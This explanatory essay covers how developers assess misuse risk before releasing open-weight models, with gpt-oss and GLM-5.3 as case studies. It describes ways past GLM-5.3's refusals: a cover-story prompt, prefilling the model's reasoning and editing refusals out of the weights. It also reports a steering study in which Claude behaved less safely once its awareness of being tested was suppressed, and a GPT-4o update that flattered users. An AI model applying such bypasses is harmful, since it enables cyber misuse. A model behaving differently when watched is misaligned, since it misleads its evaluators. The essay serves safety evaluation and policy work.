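A developer can't withdraw a model's weights after publishing them, but it can attack the model beforehand to see what it is about to release. OpenAI did this in 2025 with its open-weight model gpt-oss. A year later, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which was much better at hacking. A month after the weights came out, a competitor published the results of tampering with the model.

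### OpenAI's simulated attacker

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. Developers of earlier open-weight models had estimated possible harms by measuring how often the released version refused unsafe requests, but the researchers point out that a determined attacker has no reason to use a model as released. The fine-tuning results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss-120b.

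The researchers imagined an attacker who understands machine learning, can collect specialist training data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They also gave this attacker OpenAI's own best methods for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Few criminals have comparable resources. These assumptions make sense for a test meant to find an upper limit, but they make the result a poor guide to what a typical attacker would manage.

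The first step was to remove refusals by rewarding the model for complying. This brought its refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly 0%, and it still answered difficult science questions about as well as before. After that, the estimate depended only on the model's knowledge and abilities.

In biology, the researchers trained the model on specialist tasks while it used a web browser. Its scores rose substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the tampered model exceeded the researchers' approximate baseline for human experts. Testing only the released model's refusals would have missed this capability. The tampered model still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

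Training for cybersecurity achieved much less. After practice on 264 hacking puzzles, the model improved slightly on professional-level puzzles, but within the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, every model the researchers tested scored zero unless given hints. Training had no refusals to remove, because the original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and giving up too early. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on a live system probably couldn't.

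### What gpt-oss added to existing models

Because OpenAI could not withdraw gpt-oss after release, Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases. They compared the tampered model with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

On OpenAI's own biology tests, tampered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the rest. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats.

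For the biology tests, the researchers used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse as the baseline. It represented the most an attacker could get from the closed model by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking parts. In effect, they compared tampering with an open model to a perfect prompt attack on a closed one. Real jailbreaks can fail, make the answers worse or get an account banned, so this baseline probably overstated what attackers could already obtain and understated what gpt-oss would add.

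The comparison with open models probably erred the other way, overstating what the release would add. Wallace and colleagues did not tamper with the rival models or give them the same tools, and say they therefore underestimated what those models could do at worst. Suppose tampered gpt-oss scores 60 on a test and an untouched rival scores 55. The release seems to add 5 points, but if the same training would have raised the rival to 62, the release adds nothing. For a developer deciding whether to release, this error is at least on the cautious side.

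OpenAI's researchers concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing what open models could do. On most tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss did without browsing. The exception was a new test of troubleshooting laboratory work, on which even the unmodified gpt-oss did significantly better than other open models.

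The researchers acknowledge another weakness in a rule based only on marginal risk. If the rule allows each new open model to be 2 points more dangerous than the best one before it, ten releases can add 20 points without any of them failing the test. They recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.

### The effect of halving the biology data

Before training gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered harmful material out of the data and cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half. OpenAI's o4-mini scored about as well on general tests but was trained without the same reduction, so if the reduction had worked, gpt-oss should have done worse than o4-mini in biology. Wallace and colleagues trained both models not to refuse requests and found that gpt-oss did not do worse.

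This is weak evidence against data filtering in general. A model that sees half as many documents on a subject may still learn most of what they contain. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, removed every document that their blocklist flagged, and their filtered models resisted fine-tuning for a long time. The comparison also covers only two models, which may have differed in other ways. Wallace and colleagues suggest a possible upside, that an attacker might not gain much from training gpt-oss on extra biology text. They did not test this, and they list restoring the filtered documents among the steps that might have made their tampered model more capable.

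### How far open models trail closed ones

The method is still useful, but its baselines are out of date. In 2025, Wallace and colleagues reported that every model they had tested was well below the "High" level in cybersecurity. By mid-2026, an open-weight model was getting about a third of the way through a simulated attack on a corporate network.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

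The range of 4 to 7 months comes partly from using two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks that each needed a particular hacking skill, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 and another closed model from four months earlier. On the simulated network, where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks. A model with enough hacking skill can also stall on the network because it plans badly over long periods.

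Safeguards hardly interfered with these tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open model, sometimes refused, but the testers got past this by repeating the request a few times. They made no special effort to get the best performance from either model, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

A lag this short means that a developer's assessment of marginal risk against other models can be out of date within months. It also limits how long defenders have to fix their systems before attackers can download a model that matches today's closed ones. AISI cautioned that it couldn't predict from its figures whether open models would catch up as quickly after the unusually large jump that closed models made in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave only selected defenders access to that model because it could build exploits. Z.ai's next model soon provided a test of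 whether open models could catch up as quickly.

### A prompt-only assessment of GLM-5.2

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, had assessed GLM-5.2 in July, using only prompts to test its safeguards. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on it. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models CAISI had tested, but much more often than American ones.

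But GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI gave it ten exploit-building tasks without an openly malicious purpose. CAISI didn't need to attack the model's safeguards to get that help. The refusal results depended on how obviously bad the request sounded, which an attacker can easily change.

CAISI called its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, since anyone with the weights can also remove the refusals, and CAISI did not test a version with them removed. A reader who saw only the first result, that the model refused most malicious requests with or without a jailbreak, could easily have taken GLM-5.2 for a fairly safe release. That conclusion would have been more reasonable for a model with the same scores served through an API.

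### Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) that the company had trained the model to find software vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Only selected security partners could use the model in the meantime.

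An AI governance researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, said they knew of no Chinese lab that had previously publicly justified delaying a release of weights on safety grounds. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists the protections Z.ai described: screening of risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights, so a downloaded copy comes without the screening and monitoring.

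After the two weeks, Z.ai released the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts these "temporary guardrails" with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using the companies' most capable hacking models.

A delay can still help if defenders use the time well. Anthropic says its early-access partners for Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, but they had months, while Z.ai's partners had two weeks. Extra time also does little to make refusal training harder to remove, because tamper-resistant training has done poorly in outside tests.

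### Three ways past GLM-5.3's refusals

Anthropic published its own tests on 29 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, and that the attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells access to Claude without publishing its weights, so it stands to gain if customers and governments see open-weight models as dangerous.

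The range of 64% to 100% combines three kinds of attack, which Vonk (2026) separates in the blog post *Open weights, no brakes*. Vonk usually argues for running models locally. Anthropic ran each variant 50 times.

| Attack | Kind | Success on GLM-5.3 | On Claude through the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cover story about an authorised exercise | Prompt attack | 64% | Tried without success |
| Writing the start of the model's reasoning | Prefill attack | 92% | Not possible; the API doesn't allow it |
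| Removing refusals from the weights | Weight attack | 100% | Not possible; the weights aren't available |

Only the first row compares the two models under the same attack. The difference there, 64% against 0%, is good evidence that GLM-5.3 was easier to trick with text. The evidence that Claude is hard to trick is weaker. If Claude also had 50 tries, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 6%, and an attacker targeting Claude might develop a different cover story from the one that worked on GLM-5.3.

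The other two rows show what Anthropic's API prevents, but not whether Claude's weights would withstand the same tampering. The figures are a fair comparison of the risks each company created by its choice of release, because attackers can edit one model and not the other. They don't measure how well the two companies trained their models to refuse.

The results also show how much a prompt-only test of GLM-5.3 would have missed. A tester who tried the cover story would have reported 64%, and one with a weaker prompt might have reported far less. The gap between prefilling and the weight edit is too small to mean much. If each figure comes from 50 runs, the gap is the difference between four failures and none.

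Anthropic's weight edit took about 2,200 hours of GPU time, which cost roughly $4,400. The company estimated that an experienced team would need about $1,200. The edited model refused 2% to 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from over 90%, and did no worse on science questions. OpenAI's study had a much larger, seven-figure budget, but that also covered teaching the model new skills. Someone who downloads an already edited copy pays nothing for the edit but still has to rent data-centre hardware, because GLM-5.3 is much too large for a laptop.

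### Four months behind, or nearly level

Removing refusals matters more when the underlying model is more capable, and the published figures on GLM-5.3's capability seem to conflict. Anthropic found GLM-5.3 almost level with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can build attacks on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. CAISI found it far behind the best American model in a separate assessment on 17 September. Most of the conflict comes from what each tester counted and which model GLM-5.3 was compared with.

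| Tester | GLM-5.3 | Compared with | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12% (50 of 410) | Claude Mythos Preview: 14% (56 of 410) | Complete exploits, per attempt |
| Z.ai | 54.4% | Claude Mythos 5: 78.0% | Partial progress, pooled over three runs |
| CAISI | 61.1% | Best US score: 100% | Partial progress, best of three attempts |

The benchmark tests models on 41 software flaws. According to CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, a model can earn up to 16 "flags" on each flaw, from reaching the faulty code to taking full control. A model that often gets halfway can therefore score well under CAISI's rules and badly under Anthropic's. Z.ai's own tests, described in its model card for *glm 5.3*, give a task credit for every capability the model achieved in any run, which raises the score further.

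Anthropic's two figures are too close to rank the models. If the 410 attempts per model were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be between 4 and 5 points, but repeated attempts on the same flaw aren't fully independent, so the real margin is probably wider. In a second Anthropic test, with 100 tasks in other software, GLM-5.3 fully succeeded on 4% and Mythos Preview on 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on none. Anthropic sees this as a threshold that the newer models have crossed. GLM-5.3's four successes are few but unlikely to be pure luck, because if GLM-5.3, GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 were equally able, GLM-5.3 would get all four only about once in 80 times.

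CAISI called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date" and put it about four months behind the best American models on a combined measure. That fits well with Anthropic's finding, since Mythos Preview was four months old when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Anthropic's headline compares GLM-5.3 with the best models of April, while CAISI's compares it with the best models of September. The lag also matches the lower end of AISI's range, so at least one open model caught up quickly with the jump that AISI had been unsure about.

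By Z.ai's figures, which the journalists Baptista and Chen reported at launch, GLM-5.3 was slightly better than Mythos 5 at finding and confirming flaws, scoring 84.5% against 83.8% on the CyberGym benchmark. It was much slower at turning them into attacks, completing 130 attack-development tasks in six hours while Mythos 5 completed 247. This is somewhat reassuring, because defenders need to find flaws to fix them, while attackers also need to exploit them.

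Anthropic's researchers also tried the model on real software in isolated test environments. One researcher spent less than an hour directing GLM-5.3 over a day, and the model found several unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainers. In another session, a smaller version of the model built a working attack from a known Chrome flaw, using computing that would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. The two sessions prove that such attacks are possible, but they don't show how often a session fails or whether someone without a security researcher's judgement could direct the model as well.

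Two more organisations tested GLM-5.3 in October. The security company Irregular had the model attempt 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. It completed three of them in at least one of several attempts, the most Irregular had seen from an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, the news site 日本時事新聞 (Nihon Jiji Shimbun, 2026) reported. Judging by their published roles, neither organisation sells a rival model, so their results are a useful check on Anthropic's claim that something had changed between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

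### Modified copies

Vonk reports that versions of GLM-5.3 with the refusals removed were online within days of its release. Wallace and colleagues had already noted in 2025 that "uncensored" versions of many open models were publicly available. In July 2026, before GLM-5.3 existed, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, listed more than 6,500 models tagged as abliterated or uncensored.

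That number shows that removing refusals is routine and that attackers don't need to do it themselves. It is a poor measure of how many dangerous models are in circulation. Uploaders choose their own tags, and one edited model can appear many times in different sizes and file formats. Many of the models are probably too weak to help with anything serious. But the count leaves out untagged models and private copies, which are the ones a careful attacker would use. It also doesn't show why people download the models. Some want to generate fiction without refusals, and security professionals have good reasons to want a model that will discuss attacks.

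The speed matters more than the total for a release decision, because a developer can't count on a period after release when only skilled attackers have an unrestricted version. With GLM-5.3, that period lasted days at most.

### Whether harm followed

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, replied to Anthropic on 6 October that he saw little public evidence of serious attacks involving GLM-5.3, more than a month after Z.ai had released the weights. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, summarises his argument against banning open models as the claim that if a model anyone can download is as dangerous as its critics fear, some of the damage should be visible.

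Lambert is right that none of the tests above measures harm. To estimate harm from an attack success rate or a benchmark score, we would also need to know how many people try to misuse the model, how many of them could not have done the same with another tool, and how often they get past their targets' defences. If any of these numbers is close to zero, the model may cause little harm even if its safeguards always fail.

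How much the lack of public evidence tells us depends on how likely anyone is to trace an attack to the model. Suppose that serious attacks using GLM-5.3 happen at a rate of λ per month, and that investigators publicly trace a share q of them within the period. Over t months, the expected number of traced attacks is λqt. If nobody has traced any, we can be 95% confident only that this number is below about 3, so

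λ < 3 / (qt)

The weights had been public for about 1.3 months. If investigators trace half of all such attacks, the true rate is probably below 5 per month, but if they trace one in twenty, it could be as high as 46 per month.

The lower figure for q seems more realistic, at least over a few weeks. When someone misuses an API-served model, the provider has a record of the conversation, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic can publish what they find. Nobody has such a record for a model that an attacker runs privately. The victim may find the malicious code, but code rarely shows which model wrote it, and victims often discover a break-in long after it happened. Public reports will therefore tend to undercount misuse of open-weight models compared with closed ones, even if both cause the same amount of harm.

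Lambert's observation counts against the most alarming forecast, in which releasing the weights leads within weeks to a wave of attacks too large to miss. But it is consistent with criminals either ignoring the model or using it quietly. The later results from Irregular and the Japanese institute don't settle which is true, because both measured what the model can do in tests. Better evidence would have to come from people who investigate real intrusions, who might, for instance, seize an attacker's computers and find which models were running on them.

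## Which threat model should set the release decision

A developer has to decide how to release a model before anyone can know how much harm it will do. Attack results are some of the best evidence available then, but people who accept the same results still disagree about which ones should count. They take four main positions: match the test to the attacker's access, add a safety margin by tampering with closed models too, report the two kinds of result separately, or decide by marginal risk regardless of the attack success rate.

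### Match the test to the attacker's access

An attack matters only if somebody can carry it out, and the form of release largely determines who can. It also determines whether the developer can respond. Casper and colleagues give the example of OpenAI, which went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o in April 2025 after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading over 3 million times a month.

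On this view, developers should test open-weight models by tampering with them, and API-served models by using prompts to attack the whole service, including its filters and account bans. This avoids penalising an API-served model for a weakness that its users can't exploit.

Access to a model can change after release. The developer may later add a fine-tuning service or publish the weights, or someone may steal them. The developer can run new tests before a planned change, but it won't have warning of a theft. A developer that chooses its threat model to match attackers' access therefore has to estimate how likely theft is and what a thief could do with the weights.

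### Add a safety margin by tampering with closed models

A provider also has to consider jailbreaks that nobody has found yet. In the unlearning study by Che and colleagues, fine-tuning nearly always matched or beat the best prompt attack, so a tampering result might serve as a cautious estimate of what future prompts could achieve. If a closed model is harmless even after tampering, its provider has little reason to worry about undiscovered jailbreaks.

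But the margin may be too large to be useful. All 21 models on TamperBench failed under tampering, and a rule that blocked every model that failed this way would block nearly every capable model, however good its provider's filters were. Tampering with the weights also doesn't test those filters.

A provider can avoid this problem by using tampering to measure what the model could do without its safeguards. If the tampered model gives little help with dangerous tasks, modest filters may be enough. If it gives a lot, the provider needs strong filters and has to search at length for ways around them.

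Providers can also widen the margin by searching harder for jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system that the company compared with its bug bounties on biological-weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. The goal was to match or exceed the bounty participants' combined findings, and Anthropic announced in October that the system had done so. Anthropic judged its own success, but we can learn more about the service from a result like this than from tampering with the bare model.

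### Report the two results separately

Mishra and colleagues want evaluators to report steering and prompt results separately because prompts almost surely can't reproduce a steered state. A combined score doesn't accurately describe the risk of either prompt-only access or published weights. Attacks on their latently trained Llama model succeeded 0% of the time with the forced word and 91% of the time with steering. The average, about 46%, overstates the measured risk from prompts and understates the risk of publishing the weights.

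Separate reporting is good practice under any of the four positions, but a developer still has to decide how much a steering failure should count against a closed model. The theorem doesn't imply that the weight should be zero, because a different internal state can produce the same harmful answer, and some internal attacks correlate with prompt attacks.

Steering can also answer questions unrelated to jailbreaks, such as whether a closed model behaves more safely when it detects a test. Mishra and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude 4.5 gave almost no unsafe responses in standard tests. When researchers used steering to suppress the model's awareness that it was being tested, unsafe behaviour increased, reaching 8% in one trial. This suggests that the standard tests overstated the model's safety, which matters to a provider even if no user can steer the model.

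### Decide by marginal risk

An attack that always succeeds adds little risk if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus that people should judge the risks of greater openness by comparing a release with existing closed models and other technologies.

The comparison still depends on attack success rates, because a developer needs to know what attackers can get from the alternatives. Suppose a new open-weight model is as capable as a closed model that only vetted customers can use. Most attackers could not have used the closed model, so the open release may add a great deal of risk.

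The baseline can also fall after the decision. If a developer justifies an open release by pointing to a closed model that is easy to jailbreak, that model's provider may fix the weakness a month later. The open release then adds risk that it didn't add at first, and the developer can't withdraw the model. Developers should therefore give more weight to alternatives that are also impossible to withdraw.

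Developers also have to make the comparison separately for each model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that the most downloaded open-weight models differ too much in capability and risk for a single judgement to fit them all.

### What the EU code requires

The European Union's code of practice combines parts of all four positions. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that signing is voluntary, but the code is meant to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for models whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm.

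The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" given the company's release strategy. It lists fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking as examples but doesn't specify which kind of model needs which test. A company that serves its model through an API could reasonably test its safeguards with prompts alone, but a company that publishes weights could hardly justify leaving out fine-tuning.

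The rules for measuring capability are stricter. Companies must draw out at least as much of the model's capability as the attackers they are worried about could, and the suggested methods include prompting and fine-tuning. Where appropriate, evaluators should get access to activations and gradients, and to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Companies must then compare the risk with safeguards to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. So even a company that will never publish its weights has to estimate what the model could do without safeguards.

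The code also requires a safety margin to account for weak testing and for attackers getting around the safeguards. It doesn't specify how large the margin must be or set a maximum attack success rate, so two companies could follow it and reach different decisions about similar models.

Under the code, the more a decision depends on a particular safeguard, the more thoroughly the company should test it. This principle is more helpful than a fixed list of attacks. If a company relies on an output classifier, testers should attack the classifier. If it relies on filtering dangerous biology out of the training data, they should try to teach the model that biology.

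The code's rules on theft account for marginal risk by exempting a model from the security commitment if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. This makes sense when the downloadable model is better at everything relevant, since a thief would gain nothing. The exemption would be riskier for a model that is weaker overall but better at one dangerous task.

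### What developers assume about attackers

Outside the EU code, developers mostly set their own tests. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) finds that governments have so far mainly required transparency about these risks. California's SB 53, for instance, makes developers disclose how they manage risk but doesn't prescribe particular technical measures.

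Zhang compared the safety frameworks of twelve developers as of April 2026. OpenAI aimed to estimate roughly the most that attackers could get from a model with the access it expected them to have. Meta wanted to model competent adversaries in "the specific deployment context". Both policies support matching the test to the attacker's access.

Most descriptions of the attackers were vague. Four of the twelve frameworks (Cohere's, NAVER's, Nvidia's and xAI's) didn't describe an attacker for either weapons or cyber misuse. Others used terms such as "well-resourced" without giving an amount. Magic, a developer of coding models, was unusually specific about one cyber threat, describing a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had largely not published such descriptions, even though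 they can't correct a bad assumption after release.

These frameworks also change quickly. Zhang used version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in April, and by July the policy had reached version 3.4 (Anthropic, 2026).

Zhang proposes making the assumptions easier to compare by describing each attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. These details affect how testers should run an attack. An attacker with little time might make five attempts, while one with more time and money might make a hundred, and their success rates could be very different.

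Stating the attack's cost in dollars would also show whether a tampering test is realistic. Zhang describes a scale from the research organisation RAND with five tiers of attacker. The second-lowest is a single skilled person with a few weeks and up to $10,000. Anthropic spent about $4,400 on computing to remove GLM-5.3's refusals, so even this attacker could afford the edit but might lack the expertise.

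The taxonomy's six attributes don't include access to the model. This omission matters little for open-weight releases, the taxonomy's focus, because every attacker has full access. A tester assessing an API would need to add access, because a student with the weights can do things that a rich expert with only a chat account can't.

### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

In November 2026, Z.ai (the developer of GLM-5.3) and the consultancy Concordia AI published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) for open-weight models near the frontier. It judges such a model by what a well-resourced attacker could get from it through fine-tuning. It allows the developer of a closed model to assess the system as deployed, with its refusal training and monitoring in place.

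Some researchers call testing with adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open release. The pre-release analysis should also cover other ways of altering a model, including steering, pruning and merging it with another model. Most users couldn't make all these changes themselves, but Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team could remove the safeguards and publish a version that anyone can run. The release decision should therefore depend more on the strongest likely attacker than on the average one.

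The results, together with the developer's other evidence about risk, place a model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for modified versions | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring of their impact |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further measures | Restrict access or release in stages, for example to vetted researchers or through an API |
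| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend or postpone the release |

Tse and colleagues want lower limits for open-weight models than for closed ones, because more people can misuse an open model and nobody can monitor them all, but they give no figure for how much lower. They recommend weighing together the model's capability, the likely attackers, the conditions of use, and society's ability to withstand the harm.

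Developers should avoid counting the risk of tampering twice. Suppose a model scores 30 on a dangerous-capability test as released and 60 after tampering. If the developer lowers its limit because tampering might raise the score, and then compares the score of 60 with that lower limit, it has counted the risk twice. It can still justify a lower limit for the tampered score because there are more attackers and the model cannot be withdrawn.

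The framework also varies scrutiny by marginal risk. Open models that exceed the best closed ones get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while those well below need only lighter checks. This saves effort, but it ties the standard to closed models, which keep improving. If they improve quickly, an open model could be well below the frontier in 2027 and still be more dangerous than any model available in 2026.

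The framework cites GLM-5.3's staged release as an example of good practice but doesn't specify which zone the model belonged in. Z.ai co-wrote the framework and has an interest in presenting that release favourably. By the framework's standard, the two-week delay matters less than what people could do with GLM-5.3 after removing its refusals, and Anthropic removed them in every test run. Z.ai's support for the framework is still significant, because Z.ai is a leading open-weight developer and the rule would sometimes stop it from publishing weights.

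### Anthropic's release pause

Anthropic's decision on 30 November 2026 to pause the general release of new advanced models depended on system-level safeguards. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company paused so that its safety and security measures could keep up. According to WORLD's *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026), the pause will last until Anthropic has better internal systems for flagging harmful use.

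This condition makes sense only for a company that controls access to its models. Better filters could make an API-served model safe enough to release without any change to its weights. Amodei (2026) makes the general point in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse a system depends on its developer's safeguards "and how they test them".

Anthropic also announced a six-week delay for its latest frontier model to give researchers time to develop new protections. Amodei said he could extend the delay in January if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Better misuse filters wouldn't be enough on their own, because someone could still steal the weights of an unreleased model.

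### One model, two release decisions

An example with invented numbers shows how the inputs combine. A developer can offer the same model through an API or as open weights. Over two years, 100 new people a month try to misuse it. The developer will release it only if it expects the model to add at most 0.5 serious incidents over those two years.

Through the API, each attempt has a 0.2% chance of success, and the provider bans an attacker after ten failures. The chance that an attacker gets through is

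1 − 0.998^10 ≈ 2%

so about two people succeed each month. After six months, somebody publishes a universal jailbreak that works for 90% of attackers, and the provider takes a month to fix it. Over the two years, about 23 × 2 + 90 = 136 people get through.

With open weights, somebody uploads a copy without refusals on the first day, and all 2,400 people get through.

The harm also depends on what the model can do once its safeguards fail. Suppose the model raises each successful attacker's chance of causing a serious incident by 1 in 1,000, compared with their best alternative tool. The API release then adds about 0.14 expected incidents and the open release adds 2.4, so the developer should serve the model but not publish its weights. The table changes one input at a time.

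| Change | API: incidents added | Open weights: incidents added |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 2.4 |
| Each attempt succeeds 2% of the time | 0.51 | 2.4 |
| The provider bans attackers after 100 failures | 0.51 | 2.4 |
| The provider can't fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 20% chance that a thief publishes the weights on the first day | 0.59 | 2.4 |
| The model adds only 1 in 10,000 to each attacker's chance | 0.01 | 0.24 |

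The API decision is sensitive to every input. Making each attempt ten times as likely to succeed, or allowing ten times as many attempts, pushes the expected harm just over the limit. Losing the ability to respond to the universal jailbreak has the largest effect. A tampering result is also relevant to this decision because it shows what a thief would get and helps estimate the harm after a successful jailbreak.

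For the open release, only the last row matters, because better resistance to prompts doesn't help when everyone can download a version that no longer refuses. The developer can publish the weights only if the tampered model adds little to what attackers already have, or if tampering fails to restore the dangerous ability.

On these numbers, an open-weight model also needs a lower limit than an API-served one. To stay within 0.5 incidents, the API-served model can add up to about 1 in 270 to each successful attacker's chance of causing harm. The open-weight model can add only 1 in 4,800, about 18 times less. The ratio would differ for another service, so applying the same reduction to all open-weight models would be hard to defend.

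Real developers would have much more trouble estimating the inputs. They can measure attempts and bans, but nobody has a reliable way to use a benchmark score to estimate how much a release raises the chance of a serious incident. The example also assumes that both releases attract the same number of attackers, and that a jailbreak gives answers as good as tampering does. It leaves out the benefits of release, too. Tse and colleagues note that open weights let defenders run and adapt a model on their own systems, which could prevent some incidents.

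### Fine-tuning APIs

A customer who fine-tunes a model through its provider can remove the refusals but not the provider's filters. Suppose the filters alone let 10% of harmful exchanges through, and refusal training had kept the success rate down to 0.2%. An attacker with ten attempts now has a 65% chance of success, and the API release adds about 1.6 incidents, three times the limit. If the provider bans the account after one failure, the release adds 0.32 incidents, which is within the limit.

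The tampering test for such a service should therefore leave the filters and account rules in place. The provider could also serve the ordinary model widely but offer fine-tuning only to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked.

### A closed model that will later become open

Releasing a model through an API first gives the developer time to watch how people use it. The EU code lists holding back the weights at first as one possible safeguard. But a good record on the API shows only that the model was safe with filters and monitoring, which releasing the weights will remove. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests whenever the form of release changes.

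A developer has to choose some safeguards long before release. It can add an output filter on the day it launches an API, but it has to filter the training data before it trains the model. If it plans to publish the weights eventually, it should decide before training what knowledge the open version must lack, or train a second model for open release.

Waiting can also reduce marginal risk. If other open-weight models catch up during the API period, the risk the model adds might fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, which would bring the open release in the example within its limit. The developer can't be sure this will happen, so it shouldn't promise a date for publishing the weights. It should also redo the tampering tests with current methods, since attackers will use them too.

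### Small increases that add up

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a large increase in overall risk. In the example, an open release that adds 1 in 10,000 to each attacker's chance of causing harm passes with 0.24 expected incidents. If five developers each publish such a model, and each model improves on the last by the same amount, every release passes. But the fifth model adds 5 in 10,000 to each attacker's original chance, or 1.2 expected incidents over two years.

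The EU code limits one version of this problem, in which a company justifies a long series of models by comparing each one only with the last. A company can do less testing if its model is similar to a "safe reference model", but the reference must either predate the code or have gone through a full risk assessment.

A fixed baseline would go further. Developers could compare each new model with what was available on a particular date, as well as with its current rivals, and move the date forward only with evidence that defences had improved. Tse and colleagues ask developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend should change the limit for release. But a developer that holds back alone can't stop others from using up the remaining margin, so a regulator or an industry body would have to set the baseline for all of them.
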